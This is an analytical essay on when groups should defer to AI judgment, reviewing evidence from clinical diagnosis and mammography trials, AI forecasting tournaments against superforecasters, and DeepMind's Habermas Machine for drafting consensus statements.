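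A second physician could help identify the cases the AI gets wrong. Two doctors who misdiagnose a patient may name different diseases, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. Suppose the hospital follows the AI unless two doctors, working separately, both name the same alternative. If errors are unrelated, both doctors will be right in about seven of the AI's 52 misses. Both will be wrong in about 103 of the 252 cases the AI gets right, but the rule does harm only when they name the same wrong disease. The rule therefore improves on the AI if that happens in less than about one in 15 of the cases where both doctors are wrong. For the emergency cases, where the gap in accuracy between the AI and doctors is smaller, the limit is about one in five.

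The published percentages are not enough to determine whether real doctors would meet that condition. Some cases are difficult because they closely resemble a more common disease, so several doctors may make the same mistake. To find out, researchers would need the doctors' unaided diagnoses and a count of how often two doctors gave the same wrong answer when the AI was right. They should also include specialists and doctors who have examined the patient.

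*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) gives an example of part of such a record by reporting how often AI advice corrected a specialist's wrong diagnosis and how often it overturned a right one. Both happened, and the advice helped most with diseases affecting fewer than one person in 100,000, the rarest group, where the doctors had initially been least accurate. Microsoft is planning tests at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations with doctors' own. If the hospital publishes the results case by case, they could settle whether doctors still improve accuracy.

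### Asking the AI before or after the clinician

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested physicians working with a customised version of GPT-4, with either the physician or the AI answering first. They recruited 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know who had written an answer marked it out of 19, giving points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

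The 27 physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. The other 43 answered first and then consulted the AI, which raised their score from 75% to 82%. The AI alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of about 90%.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was too small to reliably detect differences under about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored nine points higher. That difference was statistically significant, though the plausible range is 1 to 16 points.

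Among the physicians who answered first, the score for those decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Some of the rise may have come from looking at the case again, since the trial had no group that revised its answers without AI. Everett and colleagues credit their customised workflow for the difference between their result and that of the 2024 trial, in which access to a language model barely helped physicians. The two trials used the same cases and marking scheme, but 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so practice may also explain some of the difference.

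The trial also revealed a problem with asking the AI second. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and although the AI was instructed to disregard those answers while forming its own view, it often failed to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% when it answered first. A physician would naturally take such agreement as confirmation. Nearly all participants said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses.

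A hospital can avoid this by giving the AI only the case notes and keeping the physician's answer in a separate file until both have finished. This would also preserve a record of the physicians' unaided judgment, which the hospital loses if they see the AI's answer before giving their own. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### Letting a risk score set the number of readers

In breast screening, AI can save radiologists work without deciding whom to recall. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read each lower-risk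 examination and two read each higher-risk one, and the software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found 44% less screen reading in the AI group. Using one reader instead of two halves the reading for an examination, so a 44% cut means that nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader. The service deferred to the AI on whether an examination needed a second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every examination.

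The main risk is that a lone reader misses a cancer that a second reader would have caught. The trial therefore counted *interval cancers*, which women develop or discover between a clear screening and the next one.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

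Before the trial, the researchers decided that the AI procedure would count as non-inferior if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the usual rate, which would mean about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women. The observed rate was 12% lower than usual, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI procedure narrowly met this standard.

That result is good evidence that a service can cut its reading by nearly half without a large rise in interval cancers. It does not show that the AI procedure reduces them, because a difference this size would often arise by chance. The cancer news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the following years by 12%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59, but this difference could also be due to chance. If the two procedures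 were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven.

The higher sensitivity is less likely to be chance, but not every extra diagnosis necessarily helped the patient. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates in the table imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but that the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 80 or so extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours that the AI procedure caught early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. If AI mostly leads to earlier diagnosis, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

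The trial tested the whole procedure, so it cannot separate the effect of sending examinations to one reader from the effect of the AI's help in spotting cancers. A clinic that switched to one reader without the AI's help might save the same amount of work but miss more cancers. The result also does not support removing the last radiologist, since at least one radiologist read every examination in the trial. The trial enrolled women for less than two years, which is too short to show whether radiologists lose skill when they read far fewer images.

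### What panels do with cases only the AI flagged

In the Grampian trial described by de Vries and colleagues, arbiters decided whether to recall women whom the AI had flagged but radiologists had cleared. One in five of the women they recalled had cancer, about the same share as among women recalled through routine screening.

The yield among the women the arbiters recalled is weak evidence that they were right to dismiss the others. Other screening programmes allow a rough estimate of how many of the dismissed women would develop cancer. At the rate in MASAI's two-radiologist group, about 19 of Grampian's 10,889 women would develop an interval cancer within two years. In the Norwegian screenings that Larsen and colleagues studied, a different AI gave its highest risk score to 45% of such cancers. If the Grampian AI did about as well, it flagged eight or nine of those women, and the arbiters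 may already have caught some of them.

On that estimate, recalling all 1,290 dismissed women would have found at most one cancer for every 140 or so recalls. The yield would be higher over the full three years between British screenings, but probably still far below that of ordinary recalls. The arbiters were therefore right to reject most of the flags. They could improve mainly by picking out more of the few women who did have cancer. With 30 seconds or less for most cases, they had little chance to do so. A clinic could have them spend longer on the women with the highest AI scores, or invite those women back sooner than the usual three years.

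The London replay by Warren and colleagues shows more directly which cancers arbiters dismiss. Arbiters dismissed some because the AI marked the wrong place, but in 48 cases it marked the right place and they still decided against recall. Some of those cancers may have looked harmless, but arbiters may also discount a mark because it came from a machine. A clinic could test this by giving arbiters a mixture of cases flagged by the AI and cases flagged by a radiologist, without identifying the source. If they recall more of the AI's cases than they do when they know the source, they have been discounting its marks.

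*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that participants' remaining errors in a cancer diagnosis experiment overlapped less when they had AI help during the task, despite the risk that panel members who all see the same AI output will make the same mistakes. Without AI, participants were right 68% of the time, and simulated committees that took a majority vote of their answers were right 70.5% of the time. The committees would have reached 76% if participants' errors had been independent. With AI help, participants were individually more accurate, and voting improved their results by more.

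This is probably because the AI corrected mistakes that many participants shared, leaving mostly individual ones. That would work only where the AI is right about the cases that people usually get wrong. Where the AI is wrong, members who trust it may all make the same error, so a screening panel could have one member read each case without seeing the AI's marks.

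## Forecasting

The answer to a forecasting question does not exist when the question is asked, so no AI model could have seen it in training. Tournaments can put such questions to both people and AI, then score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in these tournaments.

### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

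As recently as 2025, AI was clearly behind expert forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test. Software generates some of the test's questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off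 events. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about four times in ten.

The human side of this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the different questions that newer systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but teams did consistently beat individuals in randomised trials. A team considering deferring to an AI needs to know how the AI's forecasts compare with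 its own after discussion. The institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, in its FutureEval tournaments. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, then compares the professionals as a team with a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each season, where zero would mean the teams did equally well.

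| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, one point is roughly a 1% relative difference in the probability the teams gave the actual outcome. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 is like giving 50% to the right outcome when the bots gave 49.9%. In mid-2025, their lead was like 50% against 41%.

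The summer lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the professionals could still be ahead by an amount that matters. However, the 2026 seasons no longer support the claim, cited in Good Judgment's July reply, that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin". Taking the median of ten forecasts provides the benefit of pooling but not necessarily that of discussion, so the objection about teamwork still applies.

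Individual professionals did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Bots also rose in the rankings of another tournament, the Metaculus Cup. Humans took the top two places in its spring edition, but by late August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, and he attributes their progress mainly to how much research they can do. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

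### Forecasts that copy the market

If a prediction market contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, or the forecasting site's crowd estimate, from ten days before their answers are due. A system can therefore score well by repeating other people's estimate. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

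*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what a pure copier would score. The scale below adjusts for question difficulty and gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always saying 50%.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
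| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models' forecasts were almost useless until the models were given the market price, and even then they were slightly less accurate than the price itself. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price. In Dominus's main comparison, 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were demonstrably better. That test was harder because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later than the price the forecasters saw. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating this later price.

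A forecast can also be less accurate than the market price and still contain information the price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a group that develops its own forecasting systems, measured this added information by fitting a statistical model to the price alone and then to the price and the forecast together. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a standard language model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcomes by about 0.1% on average, and newer models did no better than old ones. Adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%, but the size of that gain is uncertain because it comes from a single round in which 23 superforecasters answered 56 different questions. Systems that outside teams had equipped for research seemed to add more than standard models, though that evidence is fragile.

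The *Financial Times* tested AI on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, and its explanations described relying heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters beat both, for example by putting a September 2025 rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. The gain from that extra confidence was small, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.006. The test also covered little more than a dozen decisions, because the Federal Reserve makes only eight a year.

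If a busy market already covers a group's question, the group can use the price for free and should ask whether an AI improves on it. If there is no market, the AI's score on market questions may greatly overstate how well it forecasts without a price, so the group should look for results from runs in which the AI did not see one.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Groups can settle yes-or-no questions by voting, but they usually average probability forecasts. Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10. The average forecast is 70%, and its squared error is 0.09. If the event does not happen, the average forecast again has the lower squared error, 0.49 compared with a mean of 0.50 for the two forecasters.

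Averaging the forecasts improves on the members' average score by 0.01 whether or not the event happens, because the improvement depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. It equals the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean, here 0.1 × 0.1. The averaged forecast therefore always beats the members' average score unless everyone gives the same number. It may still do worse than the best member, who scored 0.04 when the event happened.

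Over many questions, the size of the saving depends on error correlation. Take each forecaster's error to be the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and suppose that everyone's errors average zero and have the same variance. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts keeps this share of one forecaster's error variance:

r + (1 − r) / n

| Forecasters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
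|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 80.2% |

Averaging two forecasts halves the variance if their errors are independent, but cuts it by only 10% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, adding more forecasters can't cut it by more than 20% in total.

An AI that has been given the crowd's forecast adds little to it. If a team forecasts 70% and the AI, given that number, forecasts 72%, the average is 71%. The team has learned almost nothing, though it may feel reassured by the agreement.

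Averaging a crowd's forecasts with those of a less accurate AI can reduce accuracy. Suppose the crowd has a Brier score of 0.10, the AI has a score of 0.156, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A plain average of their forecasts would score 0.114, worse than the crowd alone, and the best weight for the AI would be zero. If their errors were uncorrelated, the same average would score 0.064. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* cites work by Jeddi and colleagues in which models agreed more with the human consensus as they improved. If that continues, a group that switches to a more accurate model could gain less from combining the model's forecasts with its own.

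The same arithmetic probably explains why all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament, when pooled, scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the ten best scored −0.26. In spring, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, and results worsened as the team grew to about 50. The extra bots were less accurate, and many probably relied on the same few language models and news services, so their mistakes did not cancel out. The highest-placed open-source bot in spring included xAI's Grok partly because Grok's forecasts were less correlated with the other models'.

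### How an AI aggregator combines forecasts

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system they developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question separately. Each decides what to look up, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and gives a probability with its reasoning.

A supervising agent then compares the ten lines of reasoning and looks for disagreements, for instance over how often similar events have happened. It runs its own searches to settle them, proposes a new forecast, and rates its confidence in the change. The new forecast replaces the average of the ten forecasts only if that confidence is high.

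Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, and the last step corrects this. The correction, known as Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number, here about 1.73. It turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It also increases the error when a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, such as by turning 40% into 33% for an event that happens.

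Alur and colleagues measured what each step contributed on 498 ForecastBench questions from 2024.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of a survey of the public | 0.145 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.122 |
| One of the ten agents, chosen at random | 0.118 |
| A model reads all ten forecasts and gives its own | 0.117 |
| Plain average of the ten | 0.114 |
| Supervising agent that runs its own searches | 0.1125 |
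| Median of the superforecasters | 0.111 |
| Full system, after calibration | 0.108 |

Averaging the forecasts worked better than asking a language model to read them and produce a better one, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Ren and Wang gave Qwen a similar task, combining economists' forecasts. A group that wants to use a model this way should first check that the model beats the plain average. The supervising agent in Bridgewater's system was useful because it found new evidence.

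Averaging the ten agents lowered the Brier score by less than 4%. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.96 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely outcome raises every forecaster's error at once, but ten runs of one system are clearly no substitute for ten independent people. Alur and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first five forecasts.

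The difference between the full system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The system stayed slightly ahead even when Alur and colleagues applied the best calibration correction to the superforecasters' answers, so calibration alone does not explain its position. For most groups, though, the public's score is the more useful comparison. A committee without trained forecasters may score closer to the public's 0.145 than to the superforecasters' 0.111, and o3, a general-purpose model from 2025, had already beaten the public's score.

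This result has an important weakness because the system forecast events that had already happened, so its searches could have turned up the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, is skeptical of claims of parity that rest on such tests, although it describes Bridgewater's as the most careful of them. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they removed every answer that a checking model had flagged, the score barely changed.

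The system also forecast markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within about a week and a half, it scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better), but 64 questions are too few to show which was more accurate. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. A group that asks a chatbot for a forecast with web search turned off could do similarly badly on questions that depend on recent news.

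#### Adding the market price

Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the market on a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, but including it improved the combined forecast.

| | AI alone | Market alone | Weighted average | AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

In busy markets, the combination of the AI's forecast and the market price scored about 4% better than the price alone. These scores imply that the AI's errors and the market's had a correlation of about 0.8. It was still worth giving the AI a third of the weight because it was almost as accurate as the market.

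On the ForecastBench questions, a weighted average of the AI's forecast and the market price was slightly less accurate than the AI's forecast alone. The AI had already used the price to make its forecast, so the average counted the price twice. The 76 questions were also too few to estimate the weights precisely.

Seeing the price did improve the AI's own score on those questions, from 0.085 to 0.075. A group that will adopt the AI's forecast as it stands should therefore show the AI everything, including the members' views, but a group that will average the AI's forecast with its own should have the AI answer before seeing those views. Running the AI both ways costs little and lets the group compare the results over time.

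### Forecasting with a model's help

Researchers began experimenting with teams of humans and machines before language models were good at forecasting. In the late 2010s IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition. One system in the competition, SAGE, showed volunteers forecasts from statistical models and then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to those who had shown more skill. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a human crowd working without machine forecasts. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of this research, concludes that such systems often improve accuracy but that researchers don't yet know how to manage correlation between the human and machine forecasts.

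In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues gave forecasters a chat assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that accuracy improved by 24% to 28% in this study of 991 people. One version was deliberately overconfident and neglected how often similar events had happened, but it helped too. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking questions through with the assistant rather than from the quality of its advice. The study doesn't show whether these people would have done even better by deferring to one of today's systems.

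Later results have been less consistent. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well prediction markets of people, AI traders, or both forecast whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. The human market was the most accurate in some rounds, while the AI and mixed markets both beat it in others. Each round had only 30 to 40 human participants.

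*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) suggests that the outcome depends on how people use the model. In this pilot study, 77 students and other adults from Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three but made individual forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and concerned economics, business and international relations. Some teams had no AI, and others had one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had worked with it.

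| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

People who used the model to check their own guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had always answered 50%. Ming says they used it to confirm what they already thought. Those who reasoned with the model explored what might upset the expected outcome and relied on the model for the data. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives. Among people with AI, cognitive ability did not predict accuracy.

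Overall, the 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than those without it. These untrained forecasters would have done much better, averaging about 0.055, if they had submitted the models' forecasts unchanged. Even the "adopted" group cannot have deferred consistently, since the weakest model scored 0.071 on its own.

The evidence that a few people can beat the models is much weaker. It comes from a group of only nine people, whom Ming identified afterwards, and their lead over the models' average could be chance (p = 0.06). Their score was slightly worse than the market's, although the paper describes them as matching or exceeding it. Polymarket's prices are public, so anyone who looked them up could have come close to 0.035 without any skill. One participant, whom Ming excluded, had an impossible Brier score of less than zero. The reported personality differences between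 the best group and the others were as large as four standard deviations, which is extraordinary for such traits. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

A team could record its members' forecasts before and after they see the model's. After a few hundred questions, the team would know which members improve on the model's forecasts, and the others could defer to the model.

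### Questions unlike the ones in the tests

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events (quoted in Scott Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten). They argue that most of the remaining error is chance, which no forecaster can remove. For events that really have a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster will average a Brier score of 0.21. On Metaculus, bots have so far caught up with the professionals without passing them, which fits the prediction but would also fit steady improvement that has just reached the human level.

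Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, deference could save a group a lot of time and money. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

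That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three could have relied on the same published facts and could be wrong for the same reasons. Nobody will know whether they are right until 2040. The tournaments that established these systems' accuracy mostly use questions that resolve within months, and a good record on those may not carry over to slow social changes or unprecedented events.

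Alexander faced this problem when he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement supports. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He rejected the figures because he thought the question was too unusual for the systems' record to apply, and he pointed out that AI experts had outperformed superforecasters on the future of AI before. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems the first time they seriously challenged his views. His reason may be sound, but if each member of a forecasting team can make such an exception after seeing the AI's forecast, the team will end up deferring only when it already agrees. The team can prevent this by listing, before it requests any forecasts, the kinds of question that the AI's record covers.

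## Policy advice and public deliberation

Unlike forecasting teams, groups that advise on policy often never learn whether their aggregate was right, because their questions mix facts with values. Researchers who build AI for these groups therefore tend to measure whether members endorse the aggregate. They can test accuracy only on invented problems with a known best answer.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

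Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a Google DeepMind system that drafts a statement for people who disagree. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who they say proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. They ran it with UK residents, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question takes about 15 minutes and goes through these steps:

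1. Each member privately writes an opinion, with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, judging from what that member wrote.
4. The software holds a simulated election, with the predicted rankings as ballots, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
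5. The members rank those winners themselves, and a real election picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the members rank those too.
7. The members say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, which the researchers trained further on the statements and rankings of earlier participants. This training helped the system outperform Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions. Today's models may do better, but a committee that asks an ordinary chatbot to draft its statement is not using the system the researchers tested.

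Members vote on the drafts, so they are not fully deferring to the machine. If a group stopped after the fourth step and adopted the winning draft, it would be deferring to a prediction of its own vote.

### What the trials found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, though no fairer as summaries. Since the mediators were amateurs, the result does not show how the machine would compare with a professional.

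The critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, but they may have simply liked a text they had worked on. To test this, the researchers ran 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the new drafts. Members ranked the drafts written with the critiques higher than those written without them.

Opinions also moved closer together. Before and after deliberating, members said whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points and a 3–2 split scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one member switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one person changing sides in every five discussions.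 In 60% of discussions, participants said their view had not changed.

This convergence may depend more on the procedure than on who writes the statement, since opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won instead of the AI's.

#### How dissenters fared

The researchers measured whose views the statements reflected using software that places a text on a line between "yes" and "no" according to its meaning. In groups that disagreed, an average of 29% of members were in the minority. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Minority members probably had more to object to in the first statement, so their critiques moved the revised one closer to their views.

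This test of fairness is limited, because a statement can fall at the right point between yes and no and still leave out the minority's reasons. Outside judges saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view.

Although the revised statements gave dissenters extra weight, opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Dissenters may find it easier to join the majority once its statement includes a concession to them.

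#### A virtual citizens' assembly

In spring 2023 the researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
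| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. On asylum, the shift turned a minority into a majority, so a minister who received the result would want to know what caused the shift. The assembly had no groups that deliberated without the machine, and some people may have changed their minds just from thinking about the question for 15 minutes.

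The machine's wording may also have steered the groups. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" moved further in that direction. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the sample was small enough that the test could have missed a modest effect.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design treats agreement as the necessary outcome of deliberation, so a discussion cannot successfully end with members recognising that their positions are irreconcilable. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas required less than the designers suppose. People who deliberate must be open to agreement, but they may fail to reach it, and whatever they decide remains open to challenge.

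The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that deliberative approaches tend to ignore the competition for power between organised factions. Landlords and tenants, for example, might all endorse a statement that everyone deserves a decent home but still fight over the rent.

Defenders of the machine reply that people can find common ground without sharing an opinion. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement can describe a range of views, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreements. The landlords and tenants could endorse a statement that the city needs more homes and that they disagree about rent control, then use it as the agenda for a negotiation. The statement is then a proposal that people can still amend or reject, which also partly answers the worry about closing off debate.

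That is a reasonable way to use the system, but its training rewards statements that people endorse, and people can endorse a vague statement as easily as a useful one. The outside judges rated the machine's statements as more informative than the mediators', which is some reassurance for groups of five. With 500 people, a statement that most of them would accept might contain very little information. A group can guard against this by asking for a list of unresolved disagreements alongside the statement and voting on whether the list is complete.

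Palomo Hernández also criticises how DeepMind set the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a council could supply its own questions, so this objection applies more to the experiments than to the machine.

### Members who never speak to each other

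Participants write twice and judge statements twice, always in private, so nobody has to defend a view against someone who rejects it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that this is not deliberation. He thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, and he notes that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents.

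Human mediators also sometimes meet each side separately, which is called caucus mediation. Tessler and colleagues argue that this prevents confident speakers from dominating and makes it easier to express an unpopular opinion. They accept that participants lose body language and the chance to build relationships.

The study also included 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, but could not reply to each other either. Their views did not converge. This seems to favour the machine, but it does not show how the machine would do against an actual conversation.

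Some groups lose more than others by not meeting. Strangers who answer one consultation may lose little, but the members of a school board have to work together after the vote and may need to know that their opponents listened.

### Trust in the machine's objectivity

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different problem in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding how much depends on choices such as the ranking method and the model's tuning.

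The Habermas Machine chooses among draft statements using the Schulze method, a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Under this rule, a draft that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote always wins.

| | Three residents | Two residents |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Close it every day | Keep it open |
| Second choice | Close it at weekends | Close it at weekends |
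| Third choice | Keep it open | Close it every day |

Closing the centre every day beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins. A rule that protected the least satisfied resident would choose weekends, which is nobody's last choice. Both rules are defensible, and choosing between them is a value judgment that the designers have made for the group. The rules may differ less in practice. According to Palomo Hernández, DeepMind's researchers said of an earlier version they built that favouring the most dissenting member would have given similar results to maximising average agreement.

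The DeepMind researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the group statements. Sætra worries that people who think a machine is neutral will examine its statements less critically, and he calls for research on whether they judge identical statements differently when a human wrote them. Researchers could easily test this by showing the same statement to two sets of people, telling one that an algorithm wrote it and the other that a human mediator did. If people like the statement less when they think a human wrote it, some of the approval in the DeepMind trials was due to the belief that the author was an algorithm.

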